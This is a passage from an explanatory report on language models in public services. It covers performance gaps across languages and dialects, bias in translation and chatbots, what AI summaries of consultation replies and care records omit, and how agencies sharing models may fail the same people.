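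Evidence from Basque supports the view that tuning generally helps small languages. *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (2025) compared a Basque-adapted base model with its instruction-tuned version. The base model scored 2.98 when given the request alone and 3.99 when the prompt included examples of good answers, while the tuned version scored 4.57. Sainz and colleagues likewise got better results by adding Basque text to a model already tuned in English than by starting from a base model. They also state that English-focused post-training has widened the gap between languages. Both can be true, as the word game illustrates, because a model can improve for everyone but improve most for the group it already favours.

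### How large the gap is for strong models

By 2025, the best models did nearly as well on general knowledge in other large languages as in English. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page for software developers, gives results for Claude Opus 4.1, a model from August 2025. The test was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, translated into 14 languages by professional translators. Anthropic states each score as a percentage of the model's English score. This makes the remaining gap look small, so the last column gives the error rate, assuming the model got 90% right in English.

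| Language | Share of English score | Wrong answers, if 10% in English |
|---|---|---|
| German | 97.7% | 12.1% |
| Arabic | 97.1% | 12.6% |
| Hindi | 96.8% | 12.9% |
| Bengali | 95.7% | 13.9% |
| Swahili | 89.8% | 19.2% |
| Yoruba | 80.3% | 27.7% |

Tuning had made all four of the older chat models worse in Bengali, but the newer model's Bengali score was within five percent of its English score. In Yoruba, the newer model would still have made nearly three times as many mistakes as in English.

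The choice of model also matters. The weakest Claude model in the same table scored 94.3% of its English result in German but only 52.7% in Yoruba. An agency that picks a cheaper model after testing it in English and German could make its Yoruba service much worse without noticing. Models that reason before answering seem to do better. *The Token Tax* found that two early ones, DeepSeek R1 and o1, had gaps of 15 and 23 points between English and African languages, compared with 25 to 40 for the other models.

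Anthropic now publishes scores for Claude Fable 5.2 and its other current models on Global-MMLU, which covers 42 languages, and advises developers to test any language they plan to use. The newer models may well have narrowed the gap in Yoruba, but a translated exam is still a poor guide to how well they give official advice. The Basque results show that a model's knowledge of the world and its knowledge of one region can differ widely, even in the same language, and a rule about a regional benefit is closer to regional knowledge.

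Many languages have no version of such exams, so the absence of a low score in those languages is not evidence of good service.

### Dialects and the people who use them

More than 40% of people in Germany speak a regional dialect. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) tested how ten models treat dialect speakers. They took 50 Wikipedia articles in each of seven dialects, including Bavarian and Low German, and produced a standard German version of each, which a native speaker checked. Each prompt presented two writers, one using dialect and one using standard German. Another version of the prompt only stated which writer used a dialect.

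The models then assigned adjectives such as "scholarly" or "illiterate" to one writer or the other. In a second task, they made a decision about the two, such as who should visit a recruitment stall for psychiatrists and who should visit one for farmworkers. Bui and colleagues scored each decision +1 if it matched the stereotype and −1 if it did not, then averaged the scores. An average of zero means no bias.

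GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 for education when it saw only the two texts, so it made the stereotypical choice about 95% of the time. Stating that someone wrote in dialect usually had a stronger effect than showing the dialect, including in 88% of the decision-task comparisons with a significant difference. Haq and Saldías saw a similar pattern in refusals.

To test whether the models were simply treating dialect as bad spelling, the researchers randomly altered about half the words in the standard German texts. Every model showed stronger bias against real dialect than against the altered text, except on the trait of friendliness. In all 22 significant comparisons between a larger and a smaller model of the same family, the larger one was more biased against dialect text in its decisions. A shortage of German training text is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the larger models may have learned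 the social stereotype better.

Forcing a model to choose between two people probably makes the scores more extreme, because a model with only a slight lean can choose the same way almost every time. Tuning could exaggerate such a lean, just as it exaggerates a modest majority among raters. Bui and colleagues tested only finished models, so their results can't show whether that happened. The task is closer to helping a caseworker decide which of two applicants to send for a job than to answering a resident's question about a parking permit, which requires no choice between people.

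*AI chatbots are 'alarmingly' biased against dialect speakers* (Burke, 2025), an article for the German broadcaster DW, describes a 2024 study of English varieties at the University of California, Berkeley. ChatGPT's replies to varieties such as Indian, Irish and Nigerian English were 18% worse for stereotyping, 25% worse for demeaning content and 15% worse for condescension than its replies to American or British English. These figures concern how the model addressed people. A condescending reply can still be factually correct, although it may put the person off asking again.

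Two other cases in Burke's article concern whether people got a usable answer. A study published in July 2025 found that Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, gave vague or incorrect replies to people writing in African American English, and that typing errors could make the replies worse. The same month, a radio presenter rang Derby City Council's AI assistant on air to test it. It struggled when she used the Derbyshire dialect words "mardy", meaning inclined to complain, and "duck", a term of affection.

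One call doesn't show how often the council's residents have this problem. The fault may also have been in the software that turns speech into text, before any language model handled the question. The council could check by having callers ask the same question in local speech and in standard English, then typing in both versions. If only the spoken dialect version failed, the speech software would be the likely cause. If the typed dialect version failed as well, the language model or its instructions would need attention.

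### Majority usage in a fluent answer

*New pilot trials AI translations of online govt resources*, a Straits Times report (Koh, 2026), gives two examples of terms that common translation tools may get wrong. Chinese speakers outside Singapore often call a Chinatown *tang ren jie*, but Singapore's Chinatown is called *niu che shui*, after the bullock carts that once brought water to the area. The usual Malay word for government, *kerajaan*, suits Malaysia because it has a monarchy, but *pemerintah* is more appropriate in Singapore, which is a republic.

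Chinese training text is abundant, but most of it comes from outside Singapore, so models use the term that is more common elsewhere. This is much closer to mode-seeking than the failures in Amharic or Bengali, and testers can check for it in the same way as the missing fact about a child's father. If a model uses the right name once told that the page is for Singapore, it had already learned the local usage and defaulted to the common one.

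A fluent correction can do more damage than a clumsy translation. Burke recounts a case, reported by MIT Technology Review in October 2025, in which a job applicant in India asked ChatGPT to proofread the English in an application, and it replaced the applicant's surname with one that signalled a higher caste. On an official form, a changed surname might no longer match the person's identity documents. Massey University's *AI speaks English*, an interview with the computer scientist Surangika Ranathunga, has a milder example, a mathematics problem for Sri Lankan pupils in which someone travels from Britain to Sri Lanka with Ceylon tea as a gift. The arithmetic may be right, but the gift makes little sense because the tea comes from Sri Lanka.

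These cases show what can happen, but not how often. Ryan and colleagues made a more systematic comparison, using 245 questions on public issues from representative surveys in the United States, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia. They compared the probability each model assigned to each answer with the proportion of people in each country who had given it. Every tuning procedure they studied moved the models closer to American opinion relative to opinion in China, Jordan and Nigeria, but not relative to opinion in Brazil, Germany or Australia.

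This is evidence that tuning can change whose opinions a model resembles, and it fits the theory that pooled preferences favour the largest or most influential group of raters. But for three of the four chat models, the preferences came from GPT-4 or the chosen data rather than a broad panel of people, so the number of American raters cannot fully explain the result. The models are also from 2023, and a model that agrees with a country's survey answers may still give its people bad advice.

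These measurements can be unstable. Ryan and colleagues found that the reward model used to tune Starling rated 99.4% of other countries more negatively than the United States on a set of opinionated questions, but the tuned language model did not appear to share the bias. In the German study, the models tended to call dialect writers unfriendly when assigning adjectives, but treated them as friendlier when making decisions about co-workers. Bui and colleagues also had to shuffle the order of the writers and options, because models can favour a particular position. A score from one questionnaire is therefore weak evidence of a fixed set of values. An agency would learn more by testing a model on the task it will perform, using several wordings.

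### Chatbots and translation in public services

The Singapore pilot is meant to correct a language model's defaults before the public relies on them. From June to October 2026, a tool called Polyglot translated pages of the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's website from English into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. It pairs a language model with a database of approved government terms so that translations use Singapore's own names. Officials can edit the text, readers can report errors, and every translated page carries a notice that AI translated it.

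A list of terms should work well for names and titles, where one approved translation fits every page. It will not catch a mistranslated condition, such as "unless" becoming "if". Koh's report gives no error rates for the three languages, which would be the pilot's most useful result. It does give two examples of why human translation should not be treated as perfect. A sign at a 2017 event promoting Mandarin used a character meaning "disrespect" instead of one meaning "read", and a 2020 National Day show displayed unintelligible Tamil lyrics.

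In the United States, many people have no chatbot in their language. The Rutgers School of Communication and Information describes an audit of the websites for SNAP, the food benefit, in all 50 states and six territories. Of the 56 sites, 11 had a chatbot, and four of those supported Spanish. Montana's was the only one with a tool for checking eligibility. The chatbots often failed to interpret nuanced questions, particularly in Spanish.

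A lack of training text cannot be the main reason, because Spanish has more of it than almost any other language. The agencies may have used simple or old software, or supplied only English documents. Seven of the chatbots did not offer Spanish. Replacing the model would not help if nobody had given it the Spanish version of the rules. The audit relied on researchers' reading of each site, so it identifies kinds of failure but does not measure how common they are.

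New Jersey's SNAP site had no chatbot for residents, so the same team studied what the state could do. New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Advancing Language Equity in Chatbot Design for New Jersey’s Public Services* (2026) describes a prototype in English and Spanish that looks up official documents before answering. The team tested whether it was accurate and readable, and whether it served both languages equally well. They recommend regular checks by bilingual staff and a clear way to reach a person. The chatbot would also have to comply with New Jersey's existing law on translation and interpreting. The published summary supports the design in principle, but it gives no accuracy figures, so it cannot show that the prototype served both languages equally well.

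### Some service or none

Language commissioners, the officials who oversee language rights, have objected to using AI to fill gaps in minority-language services. *Fainic curtha ag coimisinéirí teanga faoi úsáid na hintleachta saorga* (Tuairisc.ie, September 2026), a report in Irish, covers criticism by commissioners from Canada. Carl Bouchard, Ontario's commissioner for services in French, argued that speakers of majority and minority languages should get the same kind of service. On this view, French speakers should not have to use AI if English speakers can talk to a person.

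Bouchard was among the speakers at a meeting in Galway two days before the report appeared. According to the agenda for the International Association of Language Commissioners' *2026 Conference* (2026), the Canadian commissioners were to discuss the "active offer", which means offering service in the minority language before anyone asks. A chatbot could make this offer to everyone at any hour, but Bouchard's objection would still apply if only French speakers had to use one.

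His argument does not depend on the model making more mistakes in French, which has plenty of training text. Even a chatbot as accurate as a person may be worse for someone who needs an official to use judgment, take responsibility or notice distress. The principle also allows AI, because an agency could offer both groups the same chatbot and the same access to staff. The principle is less helpful when an agency has no staff who speak the language and cannot hire any soon.

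Machine translation can reach people who would otherwise have no translation. Ranathunga, who advises Sri Lanka's government on AI, says people there mostly rely on tools such as Google Translate, which perform poorly in low-resource languages. Her team is preparing more than 100,000 matched sentences in Sinhala, Tamil and English, and the government is considering building its own translation systems. People already use machine translation, so withholding a better system would not return them to human translators.

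A language model also costs less than an interpreter, even in the languages that tokenizers handle worst. Somide estimates that a service on GPT-5 with a million queries a month, each with about a thousand words in and a thousand out, would cost $183,000 a year in English and $1.35 million in Amharic. That is about 1.5 cents per query in English and 11 cents in Amharic. The difference is unfair and could put a small company out of business, but 11 cents is still far less than an interpreter costs.

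Whether a flawed service is better than none depends on how much harm its mistakes do. If a wrong answer hurts a person as much as a right one helps, a system that is right more than half the time does more good than harm. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, accuracy has to exceed 80%, and if it does nine times as much, 90%. Answers about opening hours might easily meet the first standard, while advice to give up a benefit or stop a medicine should meet a much higher one. This calculation applies only if the person has no other help. A bilingual relative or a week's wait for an interpreter may be better than an instant answer that is often wrong.

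### Testing each language separately

An English test cannot replace a test in the language people will use. In the Basque study, average scores on Basque tests correlated strongly with Basque speakers' rankings of the models, above 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation was especially strong for tests that people had written in Basque rather than translated. Average scores on English tests did not correlate significantly with the rankings. Although the study compared mostly variants of one model, its results are a good reason to have local advisers write the questions.

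Those advisers should mark language and content separately. The Basque speakers did this, and rated the best 70B Basque model about level with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on language but below both on content. Someone who reads an answer in natural Basque may understandably trust it more than they should. A model can also score well on safety because it doesn't understand the requests. The small Llama model often failed to understand what people wanted in Basque, so it gave unsafe replies to only 8% of dangerous requests, compared with 20% for the large one.

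To find the cause of a wrong answer, a tester can have a person translate the question into English and then put it to the model again. If the model now answers correctly, it had the knowledge but couldn't use it in the original language. If it fails in both languages, better translation will not help, and the tester should give the model the official page. The model may also answer some questions better in the original language. Sainz and colleagues found that their models did better in English and Spanish than in Basque on equivalent tasks, except when the subject was local culture. A system that translates everything into English before answering could therefore lose knowledge that the model has in the original language.

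The test also needs pairs of standard and exception cases in every language, because the disadvantages of language and of having an unusual case may compound. In the MIT study, being foreign and being less educated compounded in this way for refusals. Suppose a benefits chatbot answers 92% of standard cases and 80% of exceptions correctly in English, but 85% and 60% in Yoruba. If exceptions make up a tenth of the questions, overall accuracy is 90.8% in English and 82.5% in Yoruba, a difference of about 8 points. For carers whose cases are exceptions, the difference is 20 points, and two in five of those who write in Yoruba get the wrong answer.

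## Checking what summaries of records and consultations leave out

An official who reads only a summary cannot notice what is missing from it. Someone who asks a model a question sees the answer and may spot a mistake, but someone whose file a model summarises may never see the summary. Details found in only one record or a few consultation replies are the easiest to lose, because a summary has to drop most of its source and repetition is the simplest sign of importance.

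Studies from 2025 and 2026 find that language models represent unusual opinions less faithfully than common ones, usually by a small margin. In British government tests, consultation tools agreed well with human analysts, but the tests mostly measured common themes.

### Counting what survives

Suppose a council consults on a plan to replace its bus station with stops on the street, and 1,000 people reply. Thirty of them point out that wheelchair users could not board at the new stops. To check a summary of the replies, a reviewer lists every distinct point, counts how many people raised it, and marks whether it appears in the summary. The table gives invented results for 40 points.

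| Replies raising the point | Points | Points that survive | Total mentions | Mentions of surviving points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 10 | 10 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 10 to 49 | 10 | 6 | 250 | 150 |
| Fewer than 10 | 20 | 4 | 80 | 16 |
| All | 40 | 20 | 2,330 | 2,166 |

The summary leaves out half the points, but the points it keeps account for 93% of all mentions. The access problem makes up only 1.3% of mentions, so a council that measured coverage by share of mentions would hardly notice that it was missing.

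A summary preserves a point only if the wording is specific enough for a reader to act on. "Some residents had practical concerns" does not preserve the access problem. But omitting six people's dislike of the colour of the shelters does no harm. Before reading the summary, the reviewer should therefore decide which points could change the decision. The reviewer should also check the summary for points that nobody made.

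The reviewer then compares how often the summary keeps points from different groups of respondents. Fewer people may raise disabled residents' needs, so the summary could leave those needs out more often just because they are rarer. A fair comparison therefore uses points raised about equally often. In the middle row, for example, the summary might keep one of the four points raised mainly by disabled residents and five of the other six. That would suggest a difference between groups, but ten points are too few to establish it, so the council would have to pool results from many summaries. For case records, a tester can add the same detail to copies of many files and count how often the summaries keep it.

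A score for overall similarity between summary and source cannot replace this count, because it can favour a summary that omits a speaker. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) show this in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* with an invented debate about office spending, in which John wants more money for doughnuts, Paul calls that a waste, and Ringo wants pastries. On a standard similarity measure, a summary that left Ringo out scored 0.71 and a legitimate paraphrase only 0.62. When the researchers scored the summaries speaker by speaker, the paraphrase scored higher, 0.56 to 0.51. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) cites a similar warning from Huang and colleagues (2023) that summaries of opinions can suppress minority views even when their meaning is close to the source.

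### Care records with the gender changed

More than half of England's local authorities use language models in social work, according to Lepone (2025) on the trade site LocalGov. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025), a study from the London School of Economics, tested whether such models describe men's and women's needs differently.

The study used descriptions of 617 older people's needs, each 200 to 500 words long, from the case records of a London local authority. Rickman made a second version of each, changing only the person's gender. Four models then summarised both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries. Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma dated from 2024, and BART and T5 from 2019.

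Gemma showed the largest differences. The table counts some of the words in its summaries.

| Words in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |

The men's summaries had about 5% more physical health terms and 8% more mental health terms. The differences are modest overall but could matter a good deal in a single case. One man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the matching summary for a woman mentioned only "subsequent health complications". Rickman also checked whether the models had invented diagnoses and found 18 cases in about 1.6 million opportunities, so the differences came mainly from leaving things out of the women's summaries.

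Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference in themes, word choice or tone, while BART and T5 showed some. Rickman notes that other researchers found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia content, so its good result may not carry over to other tasks.

The experiment tests for bias between groups and cannot detect when a model omits rare needs for both. Both versions of a record contain the same facts, so if a diagnosis is missing from both summaries, the comparison shows no difference. Llama 3 could have left the same unusual need out of every summary and still passed. The study also did not follow what care people received. Rickman is concerned because councils allocate care according to need, and a care manager may think a man with a "complex medical history" needs help sooner than a woman whose summary begins with her town house.

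### Unusual opinions and overlooked speakers

The clearest evidence about minority opinions comes from *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), which compared summaries by 18 models. For one part of the study, the researchers collected opinions from Americans, 1,000 on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI was changing people's lives. Each participant also said whether they thought their opinion differed from most people's. A model trained on human ratings then scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1.

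Every model represented the self-declared minority less well. The gap was as much as 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. The researchers then used embeddings to redefine the minority as the opinions least like those around them, and most models again represented these less well. The average gaps were 0.03 for tariffs and 0.04 for AI. Random groups of the same size differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so the small size of the minority groups does not explain the gaps.

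Less than a tenth of the people in either minority group were in both. Many of those who felt they were in a minority had written something vague, such as that more data was needed, which would be hard for anyone to summarise distinctly. The embedding method picked out unusual ideas, such as using AI to help ferment kombucha. A summary of 1,000 opinions can reasonably leave out such an idea, so a low score for an unusual opinion does not always mean that the summary omitted something important.

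The scoring model is also imperfect. Its judgments had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's, where 1 is perfect agreement. The best general-purpose model did much worse, at 0.20, but the scoring model may still be less reliable on unusual opinions. The study also cannot show whether people would have written better summaries, because no human analysts summarised the same 1,000 opinions.

Where a contribution appears in the source can also matter. Cunningham and colleagues had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches. To check how well the summaries preserved each speaker's contribution, they had another model try to reconstruct it from the summary alone, then compared the result with the original speech. Three people who checked a sample of the reconstructions judged them 96% accurate.

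The summaries generally represented speakers in the middle of a debate least well. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, left many of them out entirely, while speaking order affected GPT-5 least. Telling the models to give equal attention to all speakers did not significantly change this bias. Summarising each speech separately, then grouping the issues, positions, arguments and proposals before combining them, reduced it in all five models. A need recorded halfway through a long case file might be left out in the same way, so testers should vary where it appears.

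Summaries were also less faithful to what speakers said when their languages had less online text, although speaking order had a larger effect. The language effect appeared even when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations. The translations may have lost some meaning, or the scoring may have been less accurate in those languages.

The losses are greater when a model has to generate people's objections itself. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) asked models for feedback on proposed American regulations and compared it with public comments. Only 18 to 30% of the models' feedback matched real comments, and it lacked the arguments from personal experience that people made. Most models agreed least with labour unions, and asking them to adopt different personas did not remove the skew. This is indirect evidence about summaries, because a model given the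 30 replies about wheelchairs only has to keep the point. But it does show that a council could not replace its consultation with a simulated one. At least seven US federal agencies report using AI to help analyse real comments.

### Tools that sort consultation replies

British departments use language models mainly to sort consultation replies into themes, and officials can still read the originals. Consult, built by the UK government's Incubator for AI, first proposes a list of themes for each question. Policy staff edit the list, and a language model then marks which themes each reply contains. A need can be missed if it never gets onto the list or if the model fails to mark it in a reply.

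The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) tested the Consult tool on a consultation about reforming disability benefits. In the main test, reviewers checked 70,738 replies and left Consult's choice of themes unchanged for 73% of them. Its average F1 score was 0.816, where 1 is a perfect match. F1 combines the share of the tool's themes that the reviewer accepted with the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool had found. In a separate test, two reviewers who checked the same replies scored lower against each other, at 0.710. An earlier test on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures gave Consult a score of 0.76. The *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* (French, Ryall and colleagues, 2026) found that Consult and expert reviewers ranked that consultation's themes almost identically.

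The comparison between reviewers is biased in Consult's favour, because both reviewers started from Consult's suggestions and changed what they disagreed with. If their changes were partly different, each reviewer's result would be closer to Consult's than to the other reviewer's, even if Consult were no better than the reviewers.

A tool can also miss a rare need altogether and still get a high F1 score. Suppose each of the 30 residents who wrote about wheelchair access also complained about slower journeys, and the tool marked only the complaint about journeys. The tool would score 0.67 on each of those replies. If it handled the other 970 replies perfectly, its average score would be 0.99.

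When the Incubator for AI compared theme rankings, it excluded themes found in fewer than 5% of replies, because small changes in a rare theme's count can move it many places. It also reasoned that rare themes matter less to the overall interpretation. The cutoff makes sense for finding out what most respondents think, but it would exclude the access problem, at 3%, which a council needs to know about however few people raise it.

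Consult's mistakes were mostly omissions. Reviewers added 19,047 theme labels and removed 6,498. They also marked 4.5% of replies, or about 3,200, as making a substantive point that no theme covered. The evaluation reasonably cites this low figure as reassurance that no common theme was missing, but a problem raised in 3% of replies could lie entirely within that 4.5%. Reviewers took a median of 19 seconds per reply, so rereading all 3,200 for rare needs would take only a few working days.

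The evaluation found no meaningful difference by disability. Reviewers marked 4.41% of disabled people's replies and 4.39% of other people's as outside the themes, and Consult's F1 scores for the two groups were 0.819 and 0.815. This is good evidence that Consult did not serve disabled respondents worse on average, but it cannot show how well Consult handled needs that only a few of them had.

### What human analysts miss

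Human analysts often build their list of themes from a sample. According to the Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), the department's guidance recommends reading 100 to 200 replies. An analyst who read a random 100 of the council's 1,000 replies would have a 4% chance of missing all 30 about wheelchairs, and a 35% chance of missing a problem that ten people raised. Even when the sample includes a rare problem, the analyst may see it only once or twice and leave it off the list.

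The department's tool, CAT, processes every reply, so it could find needs that people reading only a sample would miss. It runs the replies through Google's Gemini models in several random orders to generate themes, then merges similar themes. It also keeps a separate list of "golden insights", points that few people raised but that matter to the policy.

In a blind test on 11 questions, the tool found 75% of the 165 themes that people had identified without seeing its output, ranging from 57% to 85% depending on the question. Half of the tool's own themes matched nothing on the human lists. Some may have been real points that the analysts had missed, and others may have been unimportant or invented, but the evaluation did not distinguish between them. It also did not separate rare themes from common ones in this test, so it cannot show whether the themes the tool missed were mostly rare.

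In live use, the tool found 90% of the rare themes on the final lists. But staff made those lists by editing the tool's suggestions after reading a sample of replies, so they had little chance of finding a rare theme that the tool had missed. The department's guide to sample size gives an example in which staff read 120 replies, assuming that every main theme appears in at least 5% of replies. One consultation, on booking driving tests, received an average of 25,600 replies per question. If 30 of those raised an access problem, a random sample of 120 would have a 13% chance of including at least one of them. The tool was recorded as finding 100% of the rare themes in that consultation, but this is weak evidence that it missed none.

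People also disagree about which themes a reply contains. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, human analysts scored 0.52 with one another and 0.56 with CAT. A human summary is therefore a poor standard for judging completeness. The fairest way to check which points survive would be to compare both the tool and an ordinary team of analysts against a list of points agreed by several people who had read every reply. Neither department has published such a comparison for rare needs.

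Minority views would sometimes stay in a summary if each view got space in proportion to its support. In a 400-word summary, 3% of the space is 12 words, which is just enough for "Thirty people said wheelchair users could not board at the new stops." *REFER* (2025) describes a similar method, in which a model estimates how common each opinion is, then checks the summary against those estimates and revises it. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* reports that such methods work more reliably with larger models than with smaller ones, which may estimate the frequencies poorly. Proportional space would still leave out a serious problem raised by only one person, because one reply in 1,000 would get less than half a word.

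### Whether preference tuning causes the omissions

None of these studies compared the same model before and after preference tuning, so the role of tuning can only be inferred. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* attributes the loss of minority opinions to their scarcity and to models' focus on dominant patterns. A model could have that focus before any preference tuning, and a strict length limit would push any summariser towards leaving out minority opinions.

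Rickman's care-record study gives some evidence that gender differences in summaries can arise without preference tuning. BART and T5 also described men and women differently, and they date from before preference tuning became standard for language models. *Sex and gender in digital mental health*, an article that discusses Rickman's results, takes the contrast between Gemma and Llama 3 as a sign that the bias came from one model's training choices. That is plausible, but the two models differ in their original training text as well as their later tuning.

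Preference tuning may still make omissions worse. Someone rating two summaries of 1,000 replies is unlikely to read all the replies, so they may prefer the summary that reads better without noticing that it leaves out the access problem. Tuning could then magnify that preference. Karouzos and colleagues measured a loss of output diversity on summarisation tasks, but this doesn't show whether omissions increased, because sixteen nearly identical summaries could all mention wheelchairs.

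Researchers could test whether preference tuning makes summaries leave out rare points by using the Olmo 3 checkpoints from just before and just after that tuning. Each checkpoint would summarize the same consultation replies under the same length limit, and researchers would then check which points from the replies appear in the summaries. If common points appeared equally often before and after tuning but rare ones appeared less often after it, preference tuning would be the likely cause.

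## Measuring whether many agencies fail the same people

If several agencies use one model, they may make no more mistakes in total than before, but the same people may suffer most of them. Studies find that language models' errors overlap far more than they would by chance, even when different companies built the models. Records from a hiring platform show a similar overlap in real decisions. No one appears to have published a measurement across public agencies, so nobody knows how often their systems fail the same residents.

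### Ten agencies with the same failure rate

Suppose everyone deals with the same ten agencies, and each agency fails 5% of people. There are then 50 failures for every 100 people, however the failures are distributed.

If the failures are independent, a person has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of avoiding them all and a 40% chance of experiencing at least one. The chance that all ten agencies fail the same person is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. At the other extreme, if all ten agencies use the same model with the same inputs and always get the same result, they all fail the same 5% of people and serve everyone else correctly. The middle column of the table shows a case in between, where half of each agency's failures come from a shared weakness that affects the same 2.5% of people at every agency, and the rest are independent.

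| Agencies that fail the person | Independent failures | Half shared | Completely shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9% | 75.2% | 95% |
| One | 31.5% | 19.8% | 0% |
| Two | 7.5% | 2.3% | 0% |
| Three to nine | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| All ten | almost 0% | 2.5% | 5% |

When agencies share a model, many people therefore avoid an occasional mistake, but every agency fails the same few people. Whether this is unfair is a separate question from how often it happens.

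Even if all agencies used the same model, they would probably not all fail the same people, because they ask different questions and hold different records. A model that assumes a child's father is easy to reach could mislead a carer about a benefit, a school place and a passport, but the assumption would do no harm when the carer renews a driving licence. Agencies with different models can also fail the same person if they all rely on the same incorrect record.

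A job applicant can try another employer, but a carer can't claim Guardian's Allowance from a different government. The carer can still ask for advice elsewhere, for example from the council's chatbot or a charity's. Suppose three such services each answer 20% of exception questions wrongly. If their errors are independent, 0.8% of carers with such questions get no correct answer from any of them, compared with 20% if the services share everything and so make the same errors.

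### Comparing joint failure with chance

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a measure of how much more often systems fail the same person than they would by chance:

ratio = share of people whom every agency fails / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

where f₁ to fₖ are the failure rates of the k agencies. A ratio of 1 is what independent failures would produce, and a higher ratio means that the failures overlap more.

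Suppose two agencies each fail 500 of the same 10,000 people. By chance, both would fail about 25 of the same people (10,000 × 0.05 × 0.05). If both actually fail 200 of the same people, the ratio of actual to expected overlap is 8. The second agency then fails 40% of the people the first one failed, compared with 5% of people overall. The ordinary correlation coefficient between the two agencies' failures is (0.02 − 0.0025)/(0.05 × 0.95), or about 0.37.

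The ratio's maximum depends on the failure rates and the number of agencies. It is 20 for two agencies that each fail 5% of people, 2 for two agencies that each fail half, and about 500 billion for ten agencies that each fail 5%. A report should therefore give the failure rates and the observed joint failures along with the ratio.

A high ratio does not prove that the agencies share a model, because some cases are harder for everyone. Suppose a tenth of cases are hard, and each agency gets 32% of those wrong and 2% of the others. Each agency then fails 5% of people overall. Even if their systems have nothing in common, two agencies will both fail about 1.06% of people (0.1 × 0.32² + 0.9 × 0.02²), which gives a ratio of 4.2.

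### Experiments with shared data and shared models

To test whether sharing raises the ratio, Bommasani and colleagues first trained simple prediction models on records about people. In one test, three models used American census data to predict whether someone had a job, whether they had health insurance, and how their income compared with the poverty line. The researchers trained all three models on the same people's records, then repeated the test with a separate sample from the same population for each model. The first arrangement resembles agencies that predict different things about a resident with models trained on the same files.

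Sharing the training records generally raised the ratio across three datasets and four model types, with some exceptions. The models' error rates were almost identical in the two arrangements, so an agency that checked only accuracy would have seen no difference.

Sharing a foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks, gave mixed results. For photographs, the researchers compared models built on CLIP, a shared image model, with models trained from scratch. They expected the CLIP models' failures to overlap more, but found that they overlapped less. This may be because the models trained from scratch all learned the quirks of one narrow set of celebrity photographs, whereas CLIP had learned from a much broader collection.

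For both photographs and text, failures overlapped more when developers left the shared model unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top than when they retrained the whole model. Many agencies similarly use a supplier's model unchanged and add their own instructions, so these experiments give a reason to check whether their failures overlap too. However, the experiments used CLIP and RoBERTa, an early language model, and neither works like a modern chatbot.

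### Overlap in commercial systems

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, applied the same idea to commercial products. They used records from 2020 to 2022 of how systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon handled 11 test sets of speech, text and images, with three systems for each set. On every set, all three systems failed on the same item more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The table shows three of the test sets, with expected rates and ratios calculated from the published error rates.

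| Test set | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong, by chance | All three wrong, observed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIGIT (speech) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 4.9 |
| WAIMAI (sentiment of text) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% | 22 |
| FLUENT (speech) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 0.004% | 1.0% | about 260 |

FLUENT has by far the highest ratio, although all three systems failed together on only 1% of its recordings. The systems were accurate on FLUENT, so chance alone would have produced almost no joint failures. More than half of the best system's errors were on recordings that the other two also got wrong, so switching to another product would usually not have helped.

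Improving one system did little to help the people whom every system failed. When a system improved from one year to the next, about 10% of its newly correct answers were on items that both rivals got wrong, although these made up 27% of the items it could have improved on. Amazon's system corrected 78 such failures on WAIMAI between 2020 and 2021, but it also made 78 new ones.

Toups and colleagues found that difficulty explains part of the overlap. On pictures of faces, the systems failed together more often when people disagreed about the emotion shown, but they also failed together on some pictures that people found clear. Difficulty alone could explain the results across the 11 tests only if about a quarter of the items were roughly 3.5 times as error-prone as the average.

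Human experts also make the same mistakes. In a set of 656 photographs of skin lesions, two dermatologists' diagnoses overlapped more than those of two AI models. Caseworkers at different agencies may therefore not err independently either. The models' overlap varied with skin tone, while the dermatologists' did not vary significantly. Both models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than chance would predict for the darkest skin, and 1.5 points less often for the lightest.

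### Language models from different companies

Buying from different suppliers may do little to prevent shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 language models using published answers to multiple-choice questions. For questions that two models both got wrong, they counted how often the models chose the same wrong answer. This measure differs from the joint-failure ratio because it starts from cases where both models have already failed.

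| Source of the answers | Models | Same wrong answer, observed | Same wrong answer, by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm, a Stanford leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

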